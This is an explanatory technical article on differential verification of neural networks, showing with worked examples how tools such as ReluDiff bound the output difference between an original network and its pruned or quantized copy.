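# Differential verification of neural networks: proving that two similar networks give nearly the same output

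## What is to be proved, and how bounds are computed for one network

Differential verification is a method for proving that two neural networks with the same layers but slightly different weights give nearly the same output on every input in a stated region. *ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) introduced it for neural networks. The name comes from software engineering, where it means checking a new version of a program against the old one.

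The typical reason to compare two networks is compression. A team trains a network, checks it thoroughly, and then has to fit it onto a small device. To shrink it, they delete connections that seem to matter little (pruning), store the remaining weights with fewer digits (quantization), and perhaps train the result a little further to recover lost accuracy. The network on the device is then no longer the one they checked. A similar score on a test set is the usual reassurance, but it is weak evidence that the two networks agree. Accuracy compares the networks with the correct answers, not with each other, so two classifiers that are each right on 95% of a test set may still disagree on a tenth of it. A test set also covers only a tiny fraction of the inputs a network can receive. If every pixel in a single 28-by-28 grey image can change by up to three grey levels, there are as many as 7⁷⁸⁴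 possible images, a number with 663 digits.

### The claim and its three possible verdicts

A feed-forward network passes numbers through its layers in one direction. Each neuron multiplies the previous layer's outputs by its weights, sums the results, adds a constant (the bias), and, in the hidden layers, applies a non-linear function. In the networks treated here, that function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A hidden layer therefore computes ReLU(Wa + b), where W is the layer's weight matrix, b is its biases, and a is the previous layer's outputs.

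The original network is f and the modified one is f'. They have the same layers and differ only in the numbers in W and b. This includes networks with connections or neurons removed, since a pruned connection is a weight of zero and a deleted neuron is one whose incoming weights are all zero.

A proof holds for an input region X, usually a box that gives each input a lower and an upper limit. The two networks are ε-equivalent on X if

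|f'(x) − f(x)| < ε for every x in X.

When a network has several outputs, a norm measures the gap, often the largest gap in any one output. How strict ε is depends on the scale of the outputs. Paulsen and colleagues used an ε of 0.05 for networks whose scores run from −0.5 to 0.5, and 1 for networks whose scores typically run from −10 to 10, which is 5% of the range in both cases. For a classifier, it may matter only that both networks rank the same class first (Top-1 equivalence), which is a different claim and needs different treatment.

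An attempt at a proof can end in three ways. ReluDiff, the tool that Paulsen and colleagues built, computes limits on f'(x) − f(x) over the whole region. If the limits lie within ε of zero, the verdict is "verified". Otherwise, the tool tries a fixed number of concrete inputs. If the networks differ by ε or more on any of them, that input is a counterexample and the verdict is "falsified". Anyone can check a counterexample by running both networks on it once. If the tool finds no counterexample, it refines its analysis and tries again. If it runs out of time, the verdict is "unknown". An unknown verdict is not evidence against the copy, because the networks may agree to within ε even though the computed limits are too wide to show it.

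### Intervals and formulas

Nearly all the work therefore lies in computing limits that are narrow enough. The techniques for doing this with two networks grew out of those for one, and a function that Paulsen and colleagues use as an example is small enough to show them by hand. It is a network with two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(5x₁), h₂ = ReLU(2x₂), h₃ = ReLU(x₂), y = h₁ + h₂ − h₃

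The input region is x₁ in [1, 3] and x₂ in [−1, 1]. The difference h₂ − h₃ equals x₂ when x₂ is positive and zero otherwise. The true output range is therefore [5, 16], and a good method should get close to it without anyone having to notice this relation between h₂ and h₃.

Interval arithmetic is the crudest way. It replaces every number by a range and applies a rule for each operation:

- adding two ranges adds their lower ends together and their upper ends together
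- subtracting a range takes its upper end away from the other range's lower end, and its lower end away from the other's upper end
- multiplying by a constant multiplies both ends, and swaps them if the constant is negative
- ReLU replaces a negative end by zero

In the example, the three ReLU inputs have the ranges [5, 15], [−2, 2] and [−1, 1]. After the ReLU these become [5, 15], [0, 2] and [0, 1], so the output range is [5 + 0 − 1, 15 + 2 − 0] = [4, 17]. Every possible output lies in this range, but the range is too wide. An output of 4 would require h₂ = 0, which needs x₂ ≤ 0, and h₃ = 1, which needs x₂ = 1. The calculation allows this impossible combination because the separate ranges for h₂ and h₃ don't record that both neurons depend on the same input.

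Symbolic bounds keep that information by carrying a linear formula in the inputs instead of a range. Paulsen and Wang (2020) illustrate the gain in *NEURODIFF* with 3x − x for x in [−1, 1]. Interval arithmetic gives [−3, 3] − [−1, 1] = [−4, 4]. Combining the terms first gives 2x, and substituting the limits of x then gives the exact range [−2, 2]. Substituting the limits is called concretizing, and it is best done as late as possible because a formula can no longer cancel with others once it has been reduced to a pair of numbers. In general, each neuron has two formulas, one that never exceeds its value and one that never falls below it.

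Sums and multiples of linear formulas are linear, so only the ReLU can make a formula nonlinear, and often it doesn't. The input of h₁ lies in [5, 15], so it is never negative and the ReLU leaves the formula 5x₁ unchanged. If the range were entirely negative, the output would be zero. In both cases the neuron is stable, meaning that it acts as one linear function over the whole region. The neurons h₂ and h₃ are unstable, since their inputs can have either sign. The simplest remedy is to concretize an unstable neuron, giving it the range from 0 to its largest possible input. Doing that to h₂ and h₃ gives [4, 17] again.

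### Two lines around one ReLU

There is a better remedy, which most later verifiers use in some form. Suppose the input z of a ReLU lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. The graph of the ReLU runs flat from (l, 0) to the origin and then climbs to (u, u). The straight line through (l, 0) and (u, u) never passes below it, so

ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l).

Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound. A common choice is the slope of the upper line, u/(u − l), so that the graph lies between two parallel lines. Both bounds are linear in z, so one can substitute the formula for z into them and continue with symbolic bounds.

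For h₂ the input 2x₂ has l = −2 and u = 2. The slope is 1/2, and h₂ lies between x₂ and x₂ + 1. For h₃, with l = −1 and u = 1, the limits are 0.5x₂ and 0.5x₂ + 0.5. Adding up, with the upper limit of h₃ in the lower bound because h₃ enters with a minus sign, gives

5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 0.5 ≤ y ≤ 5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1,

and concretizing yields [4, 16.5]. The gain over [4, 17] is modest. It grows if one picks the lower lines with the output in mind. With slope 1/4 for h₂ and slope 1 for h₃ the x₂ terms cancel completely, leaving 5x₁ − 0.5 ≤ y ≤ 5x₁ + 1, or [4.5, 16]. The upper end is now exact. Nobody would choose such slopes by hand in a network with thousands of neurons, but a computer can search for them, and some of the strongest verifiers do.

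Some error always remains. The height of the strip is −lu/(u − l), which is 1 for h₂ and 0.5 for h₃, and it shrinks in proportion as the range [l, u] shrinks around zero. Each unstable neuron adds such an error, which the next layer multiplies by its weights. The errors also widen the ranges that the next layer receives, so it tends to have more unstable neurons. In deep networks, the errors can grow this way until the final bounds are useless.

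### Splitting the input region

A lower bound of 4.5 does not prove that y always exceeds 4.8, even though the claim is true. One can prove it by splitting the region at x₂ = 0 and analysing each half separately. For x₂ in [0, 1], both h₂ and h₃ are stable, the output is exactly 5x₁ + x₂, and its range is [5, 16]. For x₂ in [−1, 0], both neurons output zero, so the output is 5x₁ and its range is [5, 15]. Together the halves give the true range, [5, 16], which proves the claim.

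Cutting x₁ would not have tightened the bounds. The halves [1, 2] and [2, 3] give [4, 12] and [9, 17] with concretized neurons, which together span [4, 17] again. Verifiers use heuristics to choose which input to cut. ReluVal, one of the older verifiers, estimates each input's influence on the output by multiplying the width of its range by the size of the output's gradient with respect to it, then cuts the input with the highest score. This works poorly in the example. The input x₁ scores 2 × 5 = 10, while x₂ scores at most 2 × 2 = 4, so ReluVal halves the range of x₁ twice before cutting x₂ and ends with eight pieces when two would have been enough.

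Cutting the input range into pieces tightens the bounds even when no formulas are kept. For 3x − x with interval arithmetic alone, cutting the range in half tightens the bound from [−4, 4] to [−3, 3], as Paulsen and Wang show, and cutting it into quarters gives [−2.5, 2.5]. Each further round halves the excess and doubles the number of pieces. This is practical with one input or five, but with 784 inputs, cutting each just once would make 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes. Paulsen and colleagues designed their method with control applications in mind, where inputs are few, and they leave open whether cutting inputs works as well elsewhere.

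The alternative is to split on a neuron. The verifier treats negative and positive inputs to h₂ as separate cases, and the ReLU is linear in each. In a scheme called branch and bound, verifiers repeat such splits, computing bounds for each case and splitting again only the cases that are still undecided.

### Sound, complete, and how long it takes

An analysis is sound if its computed bounds always contain every value that can occur. The range [4, 17] is sound but loose. Loose bounds cannot lead to a false proof, but they can lead to what *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls false alarms, which are apparent violations that no real input produces. SobolBox, an entrant in the yearly competition for neural network verifiers, estimates output ranges from samples and local searches. Its ranges can be too narrow, so when it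 reports that a property holds, the result is a well-founded guess rather than a proof. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the report on the 2026 round, lists 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, none for an undecided question, and a penalty of 150 for a wrong answer.

Many verification algorithms assume exact real arithmetic, but both the deployed network and the verifier compute with finite precision. ReluDiff rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that its own rounding errors don't invalidate the bounds. The competition organisers had the same problem with counterexamples at the edge of a property. Their 2026 rules allow a counterexample's output to miss the required condition by up to 0.0001 without a penalty, but such a near miss no longer counts as evidence against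 another tool's proof.

A method is complete if, given enough time, it settles every question. Splitting on neurons can achieve this. With n unstable neurons there are at most 2ⁿ combinations of signs, and the network is linear within each combination, so linear programming gives an exact answer. Splitting on inputs falls just short of completeness. For ReLU networks, finitely many splits make the bounds as accurate as one likes, but if the largest gap between two networks is exactly ε, the bounds keep approaching ε and never drop below it. The search then ends only if it happens to sample an input where the gap equals ε. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) gives no completeness guarantee for its tool VeryDiff, which splits only on inputs.

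Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021) proved in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* that deciding ε-equivalence is coNP-complete. Unless P = NP, the worst-case running time of any complete method therefore grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the networks. Many, but not all, practical questions are far easier than the worst case. In one set of 60,000 questions about image classifiers that Ladner and colleagues report, the competition's winning verifier left 2,994 undecided after 1,000 seconds each.

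### The verifiers used for comparison

Five general verifiers, all built for a single network, recur as yardsticks for the specialised tools.

- ReluVal carries symbolic bounds, concretizes unstable neurons and cuts the input region.
- Neurify belongs to the same line of work but replaces concretizing by the two lines around each ReLU, which gives tighter bounds.
- DeepPoly also bounds each ReLU by linear constraints, but it does so in a single pass without splitting, and is therefore not complete.
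- Marabou comes from the tradition of logical constraint solvers, which are sound and complete in theory and often run out of time on larger networks.
- α,β-CROWN combines linear bounds, tuned by gradient ascent on a graphics processor, with branch and bound; it won the 2026 competition.

To ask a verifier about two networks, researchers usually build a merged network whose output is f'(x) − f(x), partly because the first version of VNN-LIB, the competition's standard language for stating properties, could not express a property of two networks. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) removes that limit and lets a user declare one network "isomorphic" to another, meaning that their internal nodes correspond one to one. The 2026 competition included a set of 50 questions in the new format, called isomorphic_acasxu_2026.

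### The test networks

The same few networks also recur from one study to the next. By current standards they are small.

| Networks | Task | Inputs | Hidden layers | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (45 networks) | Advise a pilot how to avoid another aircraft | 5 | 6 of 50 neurons | 5 |
| MNIST classifiers | Recognise a handwritten digit | 784 | 3 of 100, 2 of 512 or 4 of 1,024 neurons | 10 |
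| HAR classifier | Recognise what a person is doing from a phone's motion sensors | 561 | 1 of 500 neurons | 6 |

The inputs of ACAS Xu are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. Its outputs score five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right, and the advice with the lowest score is chosen. Its input regions describe whole classes of encounters, so a proof about them is more meaningful than a proof about the surroundings of a single data point. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) still uses ten of the ACAS Xu networks as test cases.

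For MNIST, Paulsen and colleagues defined two kinds of region around each of 100 test images. In the first, every pixel may change by up to three grey levels. In the second, three randomly chosen pixels may take any value while the other 781 stay fixed. The second kind suits input splitting far better because only three inputs vary. For HAR, they let each of the 561 inputs, which are statistics scaled between −1 and 1, change by up to 0.1.

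VeryDiff added a fourth kind of network to this literature, a jet classifier for CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC). The collider's detectors record sprays of particles called jets. The network uses 16 measured features to classify each jet by whether a quark, a gluon, a W boson, a Z boson or a top quark produced it. *HGQ-LUT* (2026) uses the same five classes. The network must run under strict real-time limits, which is a practical reason to prune it. Teuber and colleagues defined its input regions as boxes measured in standard deviations of the data, which cover far more of the input space than a small neighbourhood of one recorded jet.

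## Why separate bounds fail and difference bounds succeed

The most direct way to compare two networks with these tools is to compute an output range for each and subtract. Paulsen and colleagues show how loose the result can be, using f(x) = 2.1x and f'(x) = 2x for x in [−1, 1]. The true difference, f'(x) − f(x) = −0.1x, stays within [−0.1, 0.1]. Subtracting the two output ranges, [−2.1, 2.1] and [−2, 2], gives [−4.1, 4.1], which is 41 times as wide.

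Making the copy more faithful doesn't help. If f' is also 2.1x, the two functions are identical, yet the computed range of their difference grows slightly, to [−4.2, 4.2]. For two weights w and w', the largest actual difference is |w' − w|, but the calculation gives |w'| + |w|. The output ranges don't show which input produced each output, so subtracting them includes cases where f' runs on x = 1 while f runs on x = −1. The result would be the same for any two functions with these output ranges, even unrelated ones.

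Splitting the input region gradually restores the connection between the two functions. With k equal pieces, the bound in this example falls to 0.1 + 4/k, so proving that the functions differ by less than 0.2 requires at least 41 pieces, even with only one input and one weight.

Plain interval bounds lose the connection between terms that depend on the same input. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) call this the dependency problem in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, the paper that introduced ReluVal. In their tests on single networks, symbolic bounds removed about 86% of the error from plain intervals. Losing the connection loosens the bounds far more when comparing a network with a near copy, because almost all the terms in their difference should cancel, compared with only some within a single network.

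### Formulas help until the first unstable neuron

Symbolic bounds solve the example with 2.1x and 2x exactly. The difference of the two formulas is 2x − 2.1x = −0.1x, which concretizes to [−0.1, 0.1]. This works as long as both networks are linear over the whole region.

A single ReLU in each network is enough to make separate bounds loose. ReLU(2x) and ReLU(2.1x) are both unstable on [−1, 1], so a verifier that concretizes unstable neurons replaces them with the intervals [0, 2] and [0, 2.1]. Subtracting these intervals bounds the difference by [−2.1, 2], although its true range is [−0.1, 0].

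Bounding each ReLU between two parallel lines keeps some of its dependence on x. For x in [−1, 1], ReLU(2x) lies between x and x + 1, and ReLU(2.1x) lies between 1.05x and 1.05x + 1.05. Subtracting the second from the first gives a difference in [−1.1, 1.05]. The x terms nearly cancel, but the gaps between the two pairs of lines add up.

A larger example from Paulsen and Wang makes the same effect easy to see. Here f' is f with its weights rounded to whole numbers, there are two hidden layers, and both inputs lie in [−2, 2]. Neurify's method, which uses sloped lines, produces these bounds:

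| Network | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| f | −0.94x₁ − 0.62x₂ − 6.51 | 0.71x₁ − 2.35x₂ + 7.98 |
| f' | −0.94x₁ − 0.44x₂ − 6.75 | 0.75x₁ − 2.25x₂ + 8.00 |

The two lower bounds almost coincide, and so do the two upper bounds. Subtracting lower from lower and upper from upper would still be unsound, because the formulas do not rule out an input on which f is near its lower bound and f' is near its upper bound. The verifier therefore has to subtract the lower bound of f from the upper bound of f', and the constants 8.00 and 6.51 add up to about 14.5 instead of cancelling. The final range is [−21.83, 21.12], while ReluDiff's difference bounds give [−3.11, 2.56] for the same pair.

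### The merged network

Merging f and f' into one network at least lets a verifier use the fact that both receive the same input. The hidden neurons of f and f' sit side by side with no connections between them, and a last neuron subtracts the output of f from the output of f'. The merged network therefore has as many hidden neurons as f and f' together. Teuber and colleagues call it a product network, after the product programs that software verifiers use. *SimCert* (2026), a paper on certifying compressed networks, calls it the naive encoding.

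The construction is exact, so a sound and complete verifier could in theory prove or disprove any property of the difference. The analysis loses precision because the verifier has to approximate the unstable neurons.

To test how badly separate bounds fail, Paulsen and colleagues merged a network with an identical copy of itself, so that the output is zero for every input. They then had each verifier try to prove that the output stays within ε of zero. ReluVal timed out after several hours. DeepPoly could not have succeeded with any amount of time, because it cannot refine its single pass. ReluDiff proved the claim in one pass, in less than a second, for an arbitrarily small ε.

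### Two errors where there should be one

Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, work through this test on a network small enough to follow by hand. It has two inputs between 0 and 1, two hidden neurons and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y = h₁ + h₂

The input of h₁ lies in [0, 2], so h₁ is stable and its formula cancels exactly when one copy is subtracted from the other. The input of h₂ lies in [−1, 1], so h₂ is unstable. The analysis replaces it by a line plus an error:

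h₂ = 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.5 + 0.5e

Here e is a number between −1 and 1 that stands for the unknown gap between the line and the ReLU. The same step gives the second copy its own error variable, e'. On any actual input, e and e' are equal, because the two neurons are identical and receive the same input. But the analysis treats them as independent. Subtracting the copies cancels the line and the constant and leaves 0.5e' − 0.5e, which can be anything in [−1, 1]. Even the narrowest possible strip around this ReLU, which would halve the error term, would leave [−0.5, 0.5].

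DeepPoly's linear bounds don't fix this either. For an unstable ReLU, DeepPoly (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019, *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*) uses either a flat lower line at zero or one with slope 1, whichever encloses the smaller area with the upper line. For h₂ it uses the flat line. The upper line, 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.5, reaches 1, so the bound on the difference between the copies is again [−1, 1], no better than replacing both neurons by [0, 1] and subtracting.

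ReluVal can cut the region into smaller boxes, but this helps slowly. The neuron h₂ switches on along the diagonal x₁ = x₂. In boxes off the diagonal, h₂ is stable and the two copies cancel. In a box of side s on the diagonal, h₂ has the range [0, s] in each copy, so the computed difference can still be as large as s. If each cut halves a side, a proof for ε = 0.01 needs 128 boxes along the diagonal. With five inputs, as in ACAS Xu, such a boundary is a four-dimensional surface, and covering it equally finely could take on the order of 128⁴ boxes, about 270 million, for one neuron.

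In a network with hundreds of unstable neurons, each pair adds two of these unrelated errors. Verifiers that tune their lines and split on neurons, such as α,β-CROWN, do better than ReluVal and DeepPoly, but Teuber and colleagues found that their specialised tool still greatly outperformed α,β-CROWN when the weights were similar.

### Carrying the difference from layer to layer

Paulsen and colleagues adapt the remedy from the software method that gave differential verification its name. That method treats the old version of a program as an oracle, a source of correct answers, and they treat the original network the same way. Since f and f' have the same layers, every neuron in one has a counterpart in the other. The analysis can therefore move through both networks together, layer by layer, and bound the difference between each pair of neurons before errors accumulate.

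To do this, it needs a rule for getting from the differences in one layer to those in the next. Let n be the outputs of some layer in f and n' the outputs of the same layer in f', so that Δ = n' − n. The next layer multiplies by its weights and adds its biases, which gives Wn + b in f and W'n' + b' in f'. The new difference is

W'n' + b' − Wn − b.

Adding W'n and subtracting it again leaves the value unchanged:

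W'n' − W'n + W'n − Wn + b' − b.

The first two terms now share the factor W', and the next two share the factor n. Factoring them out gives

W'(n' − n) + (W' − W)n + (b' − b),

and since n' − n is Δ, the new difference is

**W'Δ + (W' − W)n + (b' − b).**

The term W'Δ is the difference inherited from earlier layers, scaled by the modified network's weights. The term (W' − W)n arises in this layer, because two neurons with different weights give different results even when they receive the same values. The last term is a constant, which Paulsen and colleagues leave out because their formulas have no biases. Adding and subtracting Wn' instead gives WΔ + (W' − W)n' plus the same constant, which is equally exact. Teuber and colleagues and Athavale and colleagues use that version.

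Difference bounds are tighter because the identity multiplies n only by the change in the weights. A verifier can usually give only loose bounds for n, and separate bounds multiply this looseness by the full weights, once in each network. If a weight has changed by 0.01, an uncertainty of 10 in n adds only 0.1 to the uncertainty in the difference. *SimCert* also attributes the tighter bounds to a small W' − W, and the advantage shrinks as the weights move apart.

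The identity also explains the result of the self-equality test. Both copies receive the same input, so Δ starts at zero. Their weights and biases are equal, so W' − W and b' − b are zero and the layer creates no new difference. Two ReLUs with equal inputs have equal outputs, whether they are stable or not. The difference therefore stays at zero through every layer, however loose the bounds on n become.

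When the two networks differ, the identity is still exact, but a tool can evaluate it only with bounds. Keeping Δ and n as formulas preserves their shared dependence on the input x. Once the tool concretizes them, its bounds must allow for the worst values of Δ and n occurring together, even if no single input produces both. The ReLUs between the layers need separate approximations, for which ReluDiff distinguishes nine cases.

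A tool that uses difference bounds still has to bound f and f' individually to obtain n and to find out which neurons are unstable. Each pass therefore takes more work than the two separate analyses alone, but the tighter bounds and fewer cuts make up for it.

### A two-layer example

Paulsen and colleagues illustrate the method on a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons, one output and no biases. The input region is x₁ in [4, 6] and x₂ in [1, 5]. The modified network f' again has the weights of f rounded to whole numbers. In the first hidden layer, the neurons receive:

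- neuron 1: 1.9x₁ − 2.1x₂ in f and 2x₁ − 2x₂ in f'
- neuron 2: 1.1x₁ + x₂ in f and x₁ + x₂ in f'

Both networks have the same inputs, so Δ is zero and there is nothing to inherit. All of the difference is newly made. For neuron 1, both weights have increased by 0.1 (from 1.9 to 2 and from −2.1 to −2), so the difference is

0.1 · [4, 6] + 0.1 · [1, 5] = [0.4, 0.6] + [0.1, 0.5] = [0.5, 1.1].

For neuron 2, the first weight has fallen by 0.1 and the second hasn't changed, which gives

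−0.1 · [4, 6] + 0 · [1, 5] = [−0.6, −0.4].

Next come the ReLUs. Neuron 2 receives only positive values in both networks, so its difference passes through unchanged. Neuron 1 is unstable in both. Its input is always larger in f' than in f, so its output in f' cannot be smaller. A ReLU can also narrow the gap between two numbers but never widen it. The difference after the ReLU is therefore in [0, 1.1]. Subtracting the separate ranges gives far wider results at every step:

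| Value | Range in f | Range in f' | Ranges subtracted | Difference bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 before the ReLU | [−2.9, 9.3] | [−2, 10] | [−11.3, 12.9] | [0.5, 1.1] |
| Neuron 1 after the ReLU | [0, 9.3] | [0, 10] | [−9.3, 10] | [0, 1.1] |
| Neuron 2 before and after | [5.4, 11.6] | [5, 11] | [−6.6, 5.6] | [−0.6, −0.4] |

So far, the difference bounds are exact, since some input reaches each end. They first become loose in the second layer, where both parts of the identity apply. Suppose a neuron there multiplies the output of neuron 1 by 2.1 in f and by 2 in f'. The difference in neuron 1 contributes 2 · [0, 1.1] = [0, 2.2], and the changed weight adds −0.1 · [0, 9.3] = [−0.93, 0]. The sum is [−0.93, 2.2], while the true range is [0, 2.11]. To reach −0.93, neuron 1 would need an output of 9.3 in f and a difference of zero on the same input. But it outputs 9.3 only at x₁ =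 6 and x₂ = 1, where the difference is 0.7, so the second-layer difference there is 2 · 0.7 − 0.93 = 0.47. The computed range is slightly too wide because the tool bounds the two terms separately, although both depend on the same input. Subtracting the two networks' separate ranges for this neuron would give [−19.53, 20].

For the output of the whole network, Paulsen and colleagues report three ranges:

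| Method | Range | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Separate intervals for f and f' | [−25.76, 22.93] | 48.69 |
| Symbolic bounds on the merged network | [−21.36, 19.13] | 40.49 |
| Difference bounds | [−0.53, 6.81] | 7.34 |

Widths are a fairer comparison than end points, because the first two ranges appear to be for f − f' and the third for f' − f. The end point 19.13 shows why the merged network's range is still wide. ReluVal's upper bound for f is −1.1x₁ − x₂ + 19.53, and its lower bound for f' is −x₁ − x₂. Subtracting them leaves 19.53 − 0.1x₁, which is largest at x₁ = 4. The input terms nearly cancel, as they should, but the constant remains, and in a network without biases it can only come from concretized neurons. Giving both networks the same input removes about a sixth of the original width, and carrying the difference through the layers removes more than four-fifths of the remaining width,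 without splitting the input region.

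## ReluDiff: nine cases for a pair of neurons

The identity for weights and biases is exact, so most of the difficulty in carrying a difference through a network lies in the ReLUs. From here on, n and n' stand for the values that enter the ReLU of a neuron in f and of its partner in f', and Δ is n' − n. The quantity to bound is

ReLU(n') − ReLU(n).

ReluDiff works through both networks from inputs to outputs, bounding n, n' and Δ for every pair of neurons. It bounds n and n' as ReluVal does, with formulas that it concretizes at unstable neurons. Suppose the concrete bounds are [l, u] for n, [l', u'] for n' and [p, q] for Δ. When the two networks' weights are close, [p, q] is usually much narrower than the other two ranges, and a good rule for the ReLU should keep it narrow.

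### The table

Over the input region, a neuron is always off (its input is never positive), always on (its input is always positive) or unstable (on at some points and off at others). A pair of neurons therefore has nine possible combinations, and for each one Paulsen and colleagues give a bound on the difference between the two neurons' outputs.

| Neuron in f | Neuron in f' | Bound on ReLU(n') − ReLU(n) | Form |
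|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 | exact |
| off | on | n' | formula |
| off | unstable | [0, u'] | numbers |
| on | off | −n | formula |
| on | on | Δ | formula |
| on | unstable | [max(−u, p), max(−l, q)] | numbers |
| unstable | off | [−u, 0] | numbers |
| unstable | on | [min(l', p), min(u', q)] | numbers |
| unstable | unstable | [max(−u, p), min(u', q)]; the lower end is 0 if p ≥ 0, and the upper end is 0 if q ≤ 0 | numbers |

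If both neurons are stable, the ReLUs add no error. When both are off, the difference between their outputs is zero. When both are on, the difference passes through unchanged, and when only one is on, the difference comes entirely from that neuron's output. In these four cases, ReluDiff can keep its formulas in terms of the network's inputs. In the other five, where at least one neuron is unstable, it uses numeric bounds instead.

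Most of the cases in this table are rare when the two networks have nearly equal weights. For a neuron to be on in f and off in f', its value must change by at least as much as its value in f on every input in the region. Paired neurons in close networks have almost the same ranges, so they are usually both off, both on or both unstable. Most of the new error therefore comes from pairs that are unstable in both networks, plus a few pairs where one range barely crosses zero and the other doesn't.

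### When one neuron is always on

When a neuron is on in f and unstable in f', the obvious way to bound the difference between its outputs is to subtract the two output ranges, which gives [−u, u' − l]. If n lies in [1, 10] and n' in [−1, 10.5], this interval is [−10, 9.5], no matter how small Δ is.

Paulsen and colleagues rewrite n' as n + Δ instead. Since n is always positive, ReLU(n) is just n, and the difference between the outputs is ReLU(n + Δ) − n. There are two possibilities:

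- If n + Δ ≥ 0, the ReLU changes nothing and the result is n + Δ − n = Δ. In this case Δ ≥ −n.
- If n + Δ < 0, the ReLU outputs zero and the result is −n. In this case −n > Δ.

Either way, the result is the larger of the two numbers, so

**ReLU(n + Δ) − n = max(−n, Δ).**

A neuron whose output was 1 can't lose more than 1, even if its input falls by 3. The maximum of two intervals runs from the larger of their lower ends to the larger of their upper ends. With −n in [−u, −l] and Δ in [p, q], this gives the bound in the table. In the example above, if Δ lies in [−2, 0.5], the bound is [−2, 0.5] instead of [−10, 9.5].

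The mirror image is a neuron that is unstable in f and on in f'. Now ReLU(n') is n', and n can be written as n' − Δ. If n' − Δ ≥ 0, the difference between the outputs is n' − (n' − Δ) = Δ, and Δ ≤ n'. Otherwise, the neuron in f outputs zero, the difference is n', and n' < Δ. The result is always the smaller number:

**n' − ReLU(n' − Δ) = min(n', Δ).**

Both identities are exact for any single input, but the bounds derived from them can be loose because they combine the ends of two ranges that may belong to different inputs. The ReLU can also extend the range of the difference at one end. If n lies in [0.1, 1] and Δ in [−3, −0.5], the bound after the ReLU is [−1, −0.1]. The upper end rises from −0.5 to −0.1 because when n is 0.1, the output can fall by at most 0.1.

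Subtracting the bounds on n from those on n' would keep part of the formula for n, which could cancel with other terms in a later layer. ReluDiff loses this possible cancellation by using plain numbers here, but Paulsen and colleagues argue that the resulting interval is almost always tighter anyway.

### When both neurons are unstable

If neither neuron is always on, both ReLUs stay in the expression, and the two identities no longer hold for every input. Slightly altered versions of their bounds still hold, and the proof is short.

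Suppose Δ ≥ 0 on some input. Then n' ≥ n, and since a ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, the output difference is at least 0. It is at most Δ, because a ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers. It is also at most ReLU(n'), because ReLU(n) is never negative. So the difference lies between 0 and the smaller of Δ and ReLU(n'). If Δ ≤ 0, the same reasoning with the signs reversed shows that the difference lies between 0 and the larger of Δ and −ReLU(n).

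Over the whole region, the difference is therefore at most the smaller of q and u', or at most 0 if q is negative. It is at least the larger of p and −u, or at least 0 if p is positive. The last row of the table gives these bounds.

The upper end in that row is tighter than in the algorithm Paulsen and colleagues printed, which uses q when Δ is never negative and u' when Δ can have either sign. They say in a footnote that the smaller of q and u' is a valid upper bound, but that they had not yet proved it when they submitted the paper. The proof is in an appendix to the longer version. For the lower end, the printed algorithm already uses the larger of p and −u whenever Δ can be negative.

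The difference matters most when Δ can have either sign. The first neuron in the example by Paulsen and Wang, where f' has rounded weights and both inputs lie in [−2, 2], shows how much. It receives

n = 1.9x₁ − 1.9x₂ and n' = 2x₁ − 2x₂.

The ranges are [−7.6, 7.6] for n and [−8, 8] for n', so the neuron is unstable in both networks. The difference before the ReLU is Δ = 0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂, which lies in [−0.4, 0.4]. There are four ranges to compare for the difference after the ReLU:

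| Method | Range |
|---|---|
| Subtracting the two output ranges | [−7.6, 8] |
| ReluDiff's printed algorithm | [−0.4, 8] |
| The tighter bound | [−0.4, 0.4] |
| True range | [0, 0.4] |

The printed rule keeps the lower end small but lets the upper end be as large as the neuron's full output. Paulsen and Wang give [−0.4, 0.4] as ReluDiff's result for this pair, which matches the tighter bound.

Even the tighter bound is twice as wide as the true range. A difference of −0.4 before the ReLU requires x₁ = −2 and x₂ = 2, but on that input both neurons are off and their outputs are equal. The interval [−0.4, 0.4] doesn't reflect this. It also loses the link to x₁ − x₂, so if two neurons in the next layer pass on the same error with opposite signs, the analysis adds the errors instead of cancelling them. NeuroDiff, the successor to ReluDiff, reduces this loss by using sloped bounds.

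### Choosing which input to cut

When a pass is inconclusive, ReluDiff chooses one input and cuts its range in half. ReluVal's rule for this choice favours the input with the most influence on a network's output, but an input can strongly influence both networks' outputs and barely affect the difference between them.

ReluDiff therefore uses gradients, which measure how quickly an output changes with each input. The gradient of f' − f is the gradient of f' minus the gradient of f. A ReLU network's gradient varies over a region as unstable neurons switch on and off, so the tool computes an interval that contains every value the gradient can take.

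The tool works backwards from the output, starting with the value 1 and multiplying by each layer's weights. A ReLU that is always on leaves the interval unchanged, and one that is always off sets it to zero. At an unstable ReLU, the tool extends the interval to include zero, since the neuron might be off. The interval for each input is the sum of the contributions from all the neurons it feeds. The forward pass has already recorded which neurons are on, off or unstable, so this step doesn't need to analyze them again.

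After doing this for both networks, ReluDiff subtracts the gradients and multiplies the difference for each input by the width of that input's range. This product is called the smear value, and ReluDiff splits the range of the input with the largest one. The width matters because an input with a large gradient but a tiny range cannot account for much of the uncertainty in the output.

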